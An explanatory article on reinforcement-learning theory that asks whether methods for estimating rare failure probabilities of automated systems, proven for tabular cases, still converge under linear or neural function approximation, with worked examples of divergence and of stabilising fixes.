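# Whether safety evaluation methods proven for small problems survive function approximation

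## What do these evaluation methods estimate, and what is proved for small problems?

Safety evaluation estimates how often an automated system will fail, ideally before people rely on it. The system may be a driving program, an aircraft's collision-avoidance logic or a language model with permission to delete files. Engineers use these estimates to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and may include them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Many of its proofs cover only *tabular methods*, which store a separate number for every state the system can be in. Real systems usually have too many states for a table, so engineers use *function approximation*, which computes the numbers from shared parameters, as a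 linear model or a neural network does, so that changing one number changes others. Proofs for tabular methods don't cover function approximation, under which a method may keep some of its guarantees and lose others.

### A crash rate of about two in a million

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) simulated a car making an unprotected left turn at a two-lane intersection with one other vehicle. The car held its lane at constant speed, while the other driver's behaviour varied at random. The car crashed with probability 1.70 × 10⁻⁶, or about twice in a million episodes. The researchers obtained this reference figure by plain Monte Carlo simulation, running the scenario a very large number of times and dividing the number of crashes by the number of episodes.

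The trouble with this procedure is its price. If the true failure probability is μ and the N episodes are independent, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of μ, is √((1 − μ)/(μN)). Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, turn this round to get the number of episodes for a relative error of ε:

N > (1 − μ) / (μ ε²), which for small μ is about 1 / (μ ε²).

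For a relative error of 10%, that comes to about 59 million episodes for the left turn and 10¹¹ for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Xu and colleagues quote a smaller figure for their intersection, 1,762,193 episodes, but they calculate it as log(0.05)/log(1 − μ), the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. An estimate from that many episodes would have a relative standard error of about 58%.

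*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that plain Monte Carlo testing of a commercial autonomous trucking system found no failures, while two learned sampling methods found some. At 95% confidence, N runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/N. Finding a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* about red teaming, the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave.

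### A failure probability is a value function

Better methods are described in terms of the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out its current form. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for instance the positions and speeds of both cars. An *action* is a choice available in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The next state is partly random, and its probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *trajectory* is one run from its first state to its last, and the *horizon* is its number of steps. Each step has a numerical *reward*, and the *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward from state s onward.

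A failure probability can be written as a value function if the reward is 1 on the step that enters a failure state and 0 on every other step, and the run ends at the failure. The total reward of a trajectory is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is the probability of failure. Xu and colleagues write the crash probability of the left turn this way. Their car's policy is deterministic, so they treat the other driver as a second agent, whose random choices are the actions that a tester can alter.

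Value functions obey the Bellman equation. With the policy fixed, and P(s′ | s) for the probability that state s′ follows state s,

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · [ r(s, s′) + V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V is 0 once the run has ended. In words, the chance of failing from s is the chance of failing on the next step plus the chance of getting through it and failing later.

A made-up chain of three states shows how to solve the equation. Call the states *clear*, *close* and *very close*, after the distance between two cars. From *clear*, half of all runs end safely and half move to *close*. From *close*, half end safely, a quarter go back to *clear* and a quarter go on to *very close*. From *very close*, 12% crash, 38% end safely and half fall back to *close*. The Bellman equation for each state is then:

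V(clear) = 0.5 · V(close)

V(close) = 0.25 · V(clear) + 0.25 · V(very close)

V(very close) = 0.12 + 0.5 · V(close)

The solution is 0.02, 0.04 and 0.14. Someone who did not know this could set all three entries of a table to zero and repeatedly recompute them from the right-hand sides.

| Sweep | clear | close | very close | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
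| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0375 | 0.135 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.01875 | 0.0375 | 0.13875 | 0.0025 |

The largest error at least halves with every sweep, whatever the starting values. Subtracting the true equations from the updates cancels the 0.12 and leaves the new error in each state equal to a weighted sum of the old errors in the states that can follow it. The weights add up to one half, because half of the ongoing runs end at each step and an ended run has a known value of 0. So no new error can exceed half of the largest old one.

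Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Chen and colleagues prove that in problems with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. The number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy therefore depends on γ and the initial error, and does not grow with the number of states. In an undiscounted problem such as the left turn, the error still shrinks because every run is certain to end, although the largest error may stay the same for a few sweeps if some states are several steps from any ending.

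A tester seldom knows the transition probabilities and has to work from observed steps. On seeing state s followed by s′, the tester moves one entry of the table a fraction α of the way toward the reward plus the current estimate for s′:

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · [ r + V(s′) ].

Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. If α shrinks at the right pace and every state keeps being visited, the random errors average out and the contraction makes the estimates converge to the true values.

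### Three families of methods

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy, the *target policy*, would perform, using data recorded under another, the *logging policy*. It is useful when no good simulator exists. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical trials and online education, where the environment consists largely of human patients or students. A hospital could use records of past treatment to estimate the complication rate of a new dosing rule before any patient receives it. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on *coverage*, which is how well the records include the states and actions that the target policy would reach.

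*Adaptive importance sampling* needs a simulator whose randomness the tester can control. The tester replaces the real distribution of events, the *nominal distribution*, with a *proposal* distribution under which failures occur more often, and then corrects for the change. The method is adaptive because the tester uses the results of earlier runs to improve the proposal. In the cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues take as their starting point, the tester simulates a batch, ranks the runs by how near they came to failure, temporarily treats the worst fraction as failures, and shifts the proposal toward them. The threshold for counting a run as a failure becomes stricter from batch to batch until it matches real failure.

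*Value-based risk estimation* estimates V directly. The evaluator fits a value function to observed steps, usually by bootstrapping, and uses its value at the starting state as the estimated failure probability. The fitted function also estimates the failure probability from every other state, so it can in principle show where in a run the risk rises. The families overlap. For example, the method of Xu and colleagues learns both a proposal to reach crashes and a value function to estimate their probability.

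The correction that makes an altered distribution usable is the *importance weight*. For a trajectory x with probability p(x) under the nominal distribution and q(x) under the proposal, the weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Let f(x) be 1 if x ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The average of the weighted outcomes under q is

E_q[ w(x) f(x) ] = Σ q(x) · [ p(x)/q(x) ] · f(x)

= Σ p(x) · f(x) = μ.

The q cancels, provided that q(x) is above zero for every failure that can really happen. Off-policy evaluation can use the same weight, with the target policy replacing p and the logging policy replacing q. For trajectories, the weight is a product of one ratio per step. Corso and colleagues show that the unknown dynamics of the environment appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel, leaving only the ratios of action probabilities, which a tester can compute exactly.

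The best proposal gives an estimate with no variance. It multiplies each transition probability by the chance of failure from the next state and divides by the chance of failure from the current state. In the three-state chain, this sends every run from *clear* to *close*, and then on to *very close* with probability 0.875 (0.25 × 0.14 / 0.04) and back to *clear* otherwise. From *very close* it crashes with probability 6/7. The run *clear*, *close*, *very close*, crash has nominal probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.015 and probability 1 × 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 under the proposal, so its weight is 0.02. A run that first loops back to *clear* has the same weight. Because every run has this weight, one simulation would give the exact answer.

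But building this *zero-variance proposal* requires the values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.14, which the tester set out to find. *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) states that, in general, the optimal transition probabilities depend on the unknown probabilities of hitting the failure set, so a practical algorithm has to approximate them. A learned value function can provide this approximation, which is why the question of function approximation arises in importance sampling.

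### Four meanings of "proven"

Researchers use "proven" for four different kinds of statement about an estimate. The weakest in practice is convergence in the limit, which means that the estimate approaches the truth given unlimited data or unlimited updates. Chen and colleagues point out that most early theory about the core algorithms was of this kind and gives little guidance on how much data a large problem needs. The tabular theorem that Xu and colleagues prove for their method is also a limit result.

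Unbiasedness holds for a finite number of runs, but it only guarantees that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. Suppose a system can crash by two routes, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and a proposal produces the first route in half of all runs and the second in one run in a billion. Almost every batch of a thousand runs will give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, half the true crash probability. About one batch in a million will contain the second route, with a weight of 1,000, and will give an estimate of about 1. The average over all batches is exactly right, but a single batch will almost never give a usable estimate.

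A *finite-sample bound* limits the error for a stated amount of data. It comes in two layers, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains: an accuracy, and a confidence that the random sample was good enough for the accuracy to hold. Such bounds expose costs that limit results hide. For plain importance weighting of recorded trajectories, Jiang and Xie give an error of order

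V_max · √( (C^H / n) · log(1/δ) ),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, n the number of trajectories, H the horizon, δ the permitted chance that the bound fails, and C the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action. They illustrate the cost with a problem that has one state and two actions. If the logging policy picks at random and the target policy always picks the same action, C is 2, and at a horizon of 20 the factor C^H already exceeds a million. The estimate still converges in the limit.

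When states and actions can be listed in a table, the error need not grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Yin and Wang (2020) count how often each state follows each state-action pair in n recorded episodes of H steps, then use the counts to estimate which states the target policy would visit. If the logging policy tries all S states and A actions about equally often, their error is, with high probability, of order √(H²SA/n) up to logarithmic factors. This is a great improvement but still not much help with rare failures. For 1,000 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, with all constants set to 1, an error of 10⁻⁶ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ recorded episodes. Yin and Wang also prove a sharper bound on the mean squared error, which shrinks when outcomes vary little, as they do when failures are rare. But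 that bound depends on the probabilities with which both policies reach each state, which an evaluator does not know.

An evaluator who has to sign off on a number therefore wants a stronger guarantee, a bound that can be computed from the data. Plain Monte Carlo has one from Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie take as the benchmark from ordinary supervised learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed failure rate in n independent yes-or-no trials is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate. The evaluator knows n and chooses δ. For rare events, an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound. For example, 1,762,193 left turns without a crash would establish with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 1.70 × 10⁻⁶.

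### What a table buys

Most of these proofs rely on two properties of a table. First, its entries are independent, so correcting one doesn't change the others, and the largest error can only shrink, as in the three-state chain. Second, the table is finite, so the data can return to every entry as often as the proof requires. In a small grid world with hazards, where the failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻³, the tabular method of Xu and colleagues settled close to the Monte Carlo values after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation.

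Both properties depend on the number of states staying small, but that number multiplies with each variable needed to describe the situation. Describing two cars, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, takes eight variables. Dividing each variable into 20 intervals gives a table with 25.6 billion entries, most of which no practical simulation will ever reach. Jiang and Xie note that when states are continuous, visiting every state-action pair repeatedly is impossible even with infinite data. The problem is worse for text: Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences.

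Dividing a continuous problem into a table of intervals does not extend the proof to it either, because the theorem then applies only to the coarser problem. When Xu and colleagues tried this on the left turn, their own method overestimated the crash probability by a factor of more than a thousand. A tabular cross-entropy method made the more dangerous error of estimating practically zero, although its proposal distribution produced plenty of crashes. The researchers suspect that it concentrated on some of the ways to crash and missed the rest.

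### Where the network enters

An approximator can replace the table in two different roles, one of which is to supply the estimate itself. When Xu and colleagues scale their method up, they replace the table of values with a Gaussian process, a regression model that interpolates between observed points, and report its output at the starting state as the crash probability. Any interpolation error at that state causes an equal error in the reported probability, and no later step corrects it.

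In the other role, the approximator only guides the sampling. In one of their two algorithms, Corso and colleagues also train a network on a Bellman-type equation for the failure probability, but they use it to decide which disturbances to simulate. They then compute the estimate from the simulated failures and their exact weights. A badly trained network makes this estimate noisier, sometimes too noisy to use, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the proposal gives every real failure a nonzero probability. Yang and colleagues use the same approach with language models. They adjust the parameters of a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common, sample from the copy, and weight each sample by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy.

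## Why can an evaluation diverge once states share parameters?

When an approximator replaces the table, each round of learning has two steps. The evaluator first applies the Bellman equation to the current estimates, as in the three-state chain, to get a new target for each state. A table can store these targets, but a linear model or a neural network usually can't reproduce them all, so the evaluator then fits it to them, normally by choosing the parameters with the smallest sum of squared errors. This fitting step is called a *projection* because it replaces the list of targets with the nearest list that the approximator can produce. Off-policy evaluation by repeated regressions of this kind is called *fitted Q-evaluation*, and Jiang and Xie treat it as the prototype of many popular methods.

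The Bellman step never increases the largest error, but the projection can increase it. If it adds more error in each round than the Bellman step removes, the estimates grow without limit.

### A system that never fails

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The example discounts future costs by a factor β per step, and its estimates diverge if β is above 5/6. A failure estimate without discounting diverges in the same way if runs end at random instead.

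Suppose every run starts in state A and moves to state B. From B, the run stays in B with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends safely. No run can fail, so the true failure probability is zero in both states. The approximator has a single parameter w and estimates this probability as w for A and 2w for B. Both estimates are correct when w = 0, so the example satisfies *realizability*, the assumption that the function class contains the true value function.

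Let w start slightly above zero. The target for A is the current estimate for B, which is 2w. The target for B is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. An evaluator who gives both states equal weight picks the new parameter w′ that minimises

(w′ − 2w)² + (2w′ − 1.98w)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w′ − 2w) + 2(2w′ − 1.98w) = 0, so 5w′ = 5.96w and w′ = 1.192w. The estimate grows by 19.2% each round. If w starts at 0.001, the estimated failure probability of B passes 100% in the 36th round. For a general exit probability e, the growth factor is (6 − 4e)/5, which is above 1 whenever e is below 0.25.

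In real operation, however, the system visits the two states very unequally. A run passes through A once and spends an average of 1/0.01 = 100 steps in B. With these weights the evaluator minimises

(w′ − 2w)² + 100(2w′ − 1.98w)²,

and the derivative condition becomes (w′ − 2w) + 200(2w′ − 1.98w) = 0. This gives 401w′ = 398w, a factor of 398/401 or about 0.9925, and w shrinks toward the truth, halving roughly every 92 rounds. A table also converges here, under any weighting. Its entry for B falls by 1% per round, and its entry for A follows one round behind.

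The table below shows one round, starting from the estimates w and 2w. Because the true values are zero, the estimates are also the errors.

| | A | B | Largest error | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, weights 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | w | 2w | 2w | 5w² | 401w² |
| After the Bellman step | 2w | 1.98w | 2w | 7.92w² | 396.04w² |
| After an equal-weight fit | 1.192w | 2.384w | 2.384w | 7.10w² | 569.77w² |
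| After a fit with weights 1 and 100 | 0.993w | 1.985w | 1.985w | 4.93w² | 395.02w² |

With equal weights, the Bellman step raises the squared error from 5w² to 7.92w² because A takes on B's larger error. The projection then removes only part of the increase. With weights of 1 and 100, both steps reduce the weighted squared error.

### Weights that match the system

If we pick a random moment from a system's normal operation and move one step on, we reach another typical moment of normal operation or the end of the run. So if we weight each state's squared error by how often the system itself visits that state, averaging the errors over possible next states can't raise their weighted mean square. A least-squares projection with the same weights can't raise it either.

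*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that the estimates from temporal-difference learning, a step-by-step bootstrapping update, converge with probability 1 if the approximator is linear and the observed states come from actual trajectories of the system under evaluation. The proof is for discounted processes that never end, but the argument also works for runs that end.

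The theorem's error bound is easiest to read in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's shorter *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. With one-step bootstrapping and a discount factor γ, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any setting of the parameters could achieve. The bound gives weak assurance about rare failures. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so if the best possible fit is off by 10⁻⁵, the bound allows an error of 10⁻³. Both errors are averages over states, weighted by how often the system visits them, so the bound permits a large error in a dangerous state that the system seldom enters.

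The same paper reports that for any sampling distribution other than the system's own, some system and linear approximator will make the method diverge. No fixed way of collecting data is therefore safe for every system, though a moderate mismatch may do no harm. In the example with A and B, the estimates shrink as long as B has more than 25 times the weight of A, which is a quarter of the true ratio. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that the method can tolerate some mismatch when a process is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Convergence in this case depends on the discount factor and the size of the mismatch. In the paper's random-walk experiments, the method tolerated more mismatch than the proof guarantees.

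The weighting is a particular concern for safety testers because they seldom want data in normal proportions. A tester studying near-collisions will collect as many as possible, and a fit to those data gives rare states far more weight than they have in normal operation. In the example, extra weight on the rarely visited state A makes the estimates diverge.

### The deadly triad

In this example, w diverges only because function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined, which Sutton and Barto's 2018 reinforcement learning textbook calls the *deadly triad*. The estimate converges if the evaluator uses a table instead of function approximation, or fits with the system's own weights. An evaluator who drops bootstrapping and fits w to the observed outcomes of complete runs gets w = 0 at once, since no run ever fails. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root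 cause is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. Each round finds the best fit to its own targets, but those targets change with the estimate.

Baird's star-shaped example of 1995 shows that estimates can diverge even without a constraint like the one above, where a single parameter forces the estimate for B to be twice the estimate for A. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) uses the common textbook version, which has seven states and no rewards. The target policy always moves to the seventh state. The logging policy does so one time in seven and otherwise jumps to one of the first six, so it visits all seven equally often. The estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. With eight weights for seven states, the approximator can represent every possible table, and a complete least-squares fit in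 each round would behave exactly like a table. Temporal-difference learning still diverges, because updates in the first six states keep pushing up w₈, and updates in the seventh state, where the target policy would spend all its time, are too infrequent to bring it back down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the deep Q-network, the best-known combination of value learning with a neural network, also has all three ingredients.

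The example with A and B diverges even though every round finds the exact best fit, so small incremental steps are not the cause either. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, traced the divergence to the fitting method, which he treated as a mapping that can expand or contract the difference between two functions. Least squares can expand it, but a method that only averages nearby values can't, and Gordon proved that such methods converge. A regression method that fits each round's targets accurately may therefore still be unsuitable for repeated use.

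Boyan and Moore, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed in the same year that the problem also arises outside constructed examples. They replaced the table with standard approximators in simple control tasks and found that the result could be "an entirely wrong policy" even in very benign cases. Sutton (1995), in a reply also called *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported good results on all of their tasks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, following a suggestion of Sutton's, attribute the conflict to how states were sampled. Baird, Gordon, and Boyan and Moore had all sampled states in proportions unrelated to how often the system itself would visit them.

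But sampling from the system's own trajectories does not guarantee convergence if the approximator is nonlinear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) describe a process that visits three states equally often and has no costs, so the true values are again zero. The approximator has one parameter, and as the parameter grows, the three estimates spiral outward from zero. The Bellman step shrinks and rotates the vector of estimates. The point on the spiral nearest the result is farther out than the starting point, so the estimates move away from the true values even though the data are entirely on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this approximator "somewhat contrived" and left open whether an ordinary neural network could behave in the same way. *Geometric Insights Into The Convergence Of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) gives a partial and fairly reassuring answer. For a class of approximators that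 includes common neural networks, the on-policy solution is, in the worst case, about as good as a linear one.

### How often deep networks diverge

With neural networks, whether an evaluation diverges depends on how much correcting one estimate changes the others. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) use a linear approximation of a training step to derive a criterion for whether the step still shrinks the largest error. Experiments are needed to determine how often networks fail in practice.

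The largest early experiment is by van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three repetitions of each, more than 57,000 runs in all. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. They called any estimate beyond 100 *soft divergence*. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available action by bootstrapping from the highest current estimate. Three settings changed the rate considerably:

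| What the researchers varied | Lower rate of soft divergence | Higher rate of soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps observed before bootstrapping | 21% with ten steps | 94% with one step |
| Size of the network | 53% with small networks | 67% with larger ones |
| Preference for replaying surprising transitions | 52% with the weakest preference | 77% with the strongest |

The effects of bootstrapping and replay match the theory of the triad, since replaying surprising transitions more often moves the data further from the policy's own distribution. The researchers had expected a more flexible network to behave more like a table, but larger networks were less stable, at least with plain Q-learning.

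No run produced estimates large enough to make the computer's arithmetic fail. Many estimates rose above a million and later fell below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this recovery by adding a second learnable parameter to the two-state example, where the estimates first grew and then converged to zero. Changes to the bootstrap target made soft divergence much rarer but did not eliminate it.

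*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers 612 training runs on simulated robots. The experiment is a deliberate stress test, with large value networks (2,048 units per layer) that lack the normalisation designers now usually add at that size. A guard stopped any run whose training loss passed 10⁸ or whose average estimate passed 10⁶. With four network updates per simulated step and a budget of 80,000 steps, it stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d, a walking robot, and 11 of 32 on Ant, a four-legged one, but none of 40 on three other robots. Smaller, standard-sized networks kept their estimates bounded on Walker2d over 40,000 steps, even with sixteen updates per step.

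The Walker2d runs differed only in the random seed, so one successful training run is weak evidence about the next. Reaching the end of the budget does not show that a run is stable, either. Of the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard did not stop, 30 had estimates that were still rising at the end, and 18 had average estimates at least as high as the lowest one at which the guard had stopped another run. After 15,000 steps, the growth rate of the estimates already indicated which runs would fail first, fairly well on Walker2d and very well on Ant, even though the estimates in the runs that later failed were typically still less than a hundredth of the level at which the guard would stop them.

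The policy changed during training in both experiments, so neither measures how often an evaluation of a fixed policy diverges. Plain Q-learning also biases its targets upward by selecting the highest of several noisy estimates. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no such selection, so the 61% probably overstates the risk of divergence in fitted Q-evaluation. However, van Hasselt and colleagues could count only impossible values, so they would have classed an estimate of 90 for a true value of 5 as stable.

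### Converging to a wrong number

An evaluator can notice when an estimate diverges, because no failure probability exceeds 1. Convergence to a plausible but false value is harder to notice, which makes it worse for a safety assessment. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy mention an early example, published by Bertsekas in 1994, in which the parameters converge but the estimates are poor, even though the approximator could have come close to the true values.

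*The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows that the error of off-policy temporal-difference learning has no upper limit, even when a linear approximator can represent the true values almost exactly. In Kolter's example, the process moves to either of two states with probability one half at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. The true values are 1 and 1.05. The approximator has one parameter, w, and estimates the values as w and 1.051w, so w = 1 is exact for the first state and off by only 0.001 for the second. The result depends on p, the share of the data that comes from the first state. With p = 0.5, the proportion the process itself produces, Kolter's formula gives w ≈ 1.00. With p = 0.70 it gives 1.31, and with p = 0.71 it gives 3.68, which makes the estimates 3.68 and 3.86. Temporal-difference learning converges in all three cases, but the answer it converges to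 grows without bound as p approaches a point just above 0.711, where learning starts to diverge. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) concludes that no general bound exists on the quality of an off-policy solution.

Kolter's converged estimates are too high, and a safety engineer might accept that as erring on the side of caution. A made-up variant of the system with states A and B errs in the other direction. Let each step in B now carry a crash probability of 10⁻⁵, with the chance of staying in B still 0.99. A run spends 100 steps in B on average, so the true crash probability is 10⁻³ from either state. Let the approximator give the estimates 2u for A and u for B. The targets are u for A and 10⁻⁵ + 0.99u for B, and an equal-weight fit gives

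5u′ = 2.99u + 10⁻⁵, or u′ = 0.598u + 0.000002.

This settles quickly at u ≈ 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, with each round removing about 40% of the remaining distance. The reported crash probability from the start of a run is therefore about 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the true figure. The function class isn't the main cause of the error, because an equal-weight fit to the true values would have given 1.2 × 10⁻³ for A and 0.6 × 10⁻³ for B. With the system's own weights of 1 and 100, fitted Q-evaluation would have reported 0.67 × 10⁻³, which is too low but the right order of magnitude.

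The usual signs of trouble are missing here. Both estimates are valid probabilities, further training doesn't change them, and at the end each differs from its target by about 10⁻⁵ or less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that a neural network's training loss can be close to zero while its value function is arbitrarily inaccurate over the full state space. The loss only measures whether neighbouring estimates agree, so an error shared across a long run of states barely affects it.

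A trained agent's good performance does not show that its value estimates are accurate. Some of the Atari agents trained by van Hasselt and colleagues played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum. An agent only has to rank its actions correctly to play well, but a safety assessment requires accurate values.

Simulating complete runs and counting crashes would show that the estimate of 10⁻⁵ is false. If the true rate is 10⁻³, about 3,000 runs would include at least one crash with 95% probability, whereas they would very probably include none if the rate were 10⁻⁵. For failures as rare as the left-turn crashes, this check would need simulation on the scale that the value function was meant to avoid.

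## Which changes to the algorithm or the network restore convergence?

An evaluator can prevent divergence by changing the regression method, the quantity it minimises, the weights on the data or the way it computes the targets. All four changes have convergence proofs, but the proofs cover different approximators, and the estimates converge to different limits.

### Regression by averaging

In the two-state example, a single parameter w gives the estimates w for A and 2w for B. If t_A and t_B are the targets for the two states, an equal-weight least-squares fit sets the estimate for B to

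0.4 t_A + 0.8 t_B.

The coefficients add up to 1.2, so if both targets are too high by the same amount, the new estimate for B is too high by 1.2 times that amount.

Gordon's 1995 convergence proof covers *averagers*, which are methods whose coefficients are never negative, add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the targets. State aggregation, for example, divides the states into groups and gives every state the mean of its group's targets. A nearest-neighbour method gives each state the mean target of the sample points closest to it. An average can't exceed its largest input, so the fit can't enlarge the largest difference between two sets of estimates. The Bellman step still shrinks that difference by a factor of γ, so each round is a contraction regardless of how much of the data comes from each state.

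The limit's error depends on how much averaging distorts the true values. If averaging the true values changes each by at most ε, the largest error e of the limit satisfies e ≤ γe + ε, so e ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

Grouping A and B under a shared estimate u makes their targets u and 0.99u, and lowers the growth factor from 1.192 to 0.995. If each step in B also has a crash probability of 10⁻⁵, the shared estimate settles at the true value of 10⁻³. It is exact only because A and B have the same true value. Near a crash, the failure probability can rise from one in a million to almost 1 over a short distance, so the groups there have to be small, and there are soon almost as many groups as entries in a table. An averager also never predicts a risk above the highest target in its data.

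### Gradient and emphatic methods

Gradient temporal-difference methods keep the linear approximator but minimise a fixed objective, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as a general way to ensure convergence on off-policy data. The usual objective is the mean squared projected Bellman error, the distance between the current estimates and the result of applying one Bellman step and one projection to them. Let φ and φ′ be the feature vectors of the present and next state, and δ = r + γφ′ᵀw − φᵀw the gap between target and estimate. The version known as TDC then makes two updates at each step:

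w ← w + α[ δφ − γ(φᵀh)φ′ ]

h ← h + β(δ − φᵀh)φ

The term δφ is the ordinary temporal-difference update. The term after it corrects for the effect of w on the next state's estimate, using an auxiliary weight vector h trained to predict δ.

With equal data on A and B, the ordinary update multiplies w by 1 + 0.48α on average, so w grows. Once h has settled, TDC multiplies w by 1 − (0.48²/2.5)α, or about 1 − 0.092α. Squaring removes the wrong sign, but it also makes a small coefficient much smaller, which slows learning. Che, Xiao and colleagues calculate convergence rates for Baird's star-shaped example in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024). By their figures, the gradient method GTD2 needs about 154,000 iterations to halve the error, compared with about 180 for temporal-difference learning with a target network.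 Fellows, Smith and Whiteson say in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) that practitioners seldom use gradient methods because the second step size is hard to tune and the auxiliary weights can add variance. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026), which extends TDC to a two-layer network, reports no earlier convergence analysis for that case.

Gradient methods can also converge to inaccurate estimates, because they have the same fixed point as ordinary temporal-difference learning. In Kolter's example, ordinary learning diverges when 71.2% of the data comes from the first state. A gradient method converges, but by Kolter's formula its estimate for that state is about −5.3, while the true value is 1.

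*Emphatic* methods leave the update alone and change its weight. They multiply each update by the importance ratio of the current action and by a running weight F, which follows the rule

F ← 1 + γρF,

where ρ is the importance ratio of the previous action. On average, F makes each state count as often as the target policy would visit it after starting from the states in the data. If half of those starts are in A and half in B, the expected numbers of visits are 0.5 and 100. A least-squares fit with these weights has a growth factor of about 0.991.

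However, F multiplies importance ratios over many steps, so its variance can be infinite. In Jiang and Xie's example problem with one state and two actions, ρ is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average of F is 1/(1 − γ), but its variance is infinite for any γ above about 0.71. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) avoids these products by estimating similar weights from the data before running fitted Q-evaluation.

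### Target networks

Deep reinforcement learning usually relies on a *target network*, a frozen copy θ of the parameters that supplies the bootstrap targets. The evaluator takes K steps of the form

w ← w + α[ r + γv(s′; θ) − v(s; w) ] ∇v(s; w),

where v is the approximator and ∇v its gradient with respect to w, then copies w into θ and starts again. K = 1 gives ordinary temporal-difference learning, and a very large K gives fitted Q-evaluation.

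*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) proves that, for linear approximators, every choice of K is a way of solving the same linear equations. If the equations have a single solution, freezing the target changes the path to the limit but not the limit itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point. When there is a single solution, a large enough K guarantees convergence if and only if fitted Q-evaluation converges.

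Baird's example meets this condition. With a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Fellows and colleagues found that the estimates diverged for K = 1, 5 and 10 and converged for K of 500 or more. The example with A and B does not meet it. There, K steps multiply the parameter by

1.192 − 0.192(1 − 2.5α)^K,

which is above 1 for every K at any step size small enough for the inner steps to settle. With α = 0.1, ordinary learning grows by 4.8% per step, and a target network with K = 10 slows this to about 1.7%. An evaluator who stops early could mistake the slower growth for stability. Wu and colleagues also show that if some features duplicate others, more steps per target can make the divergence worse.

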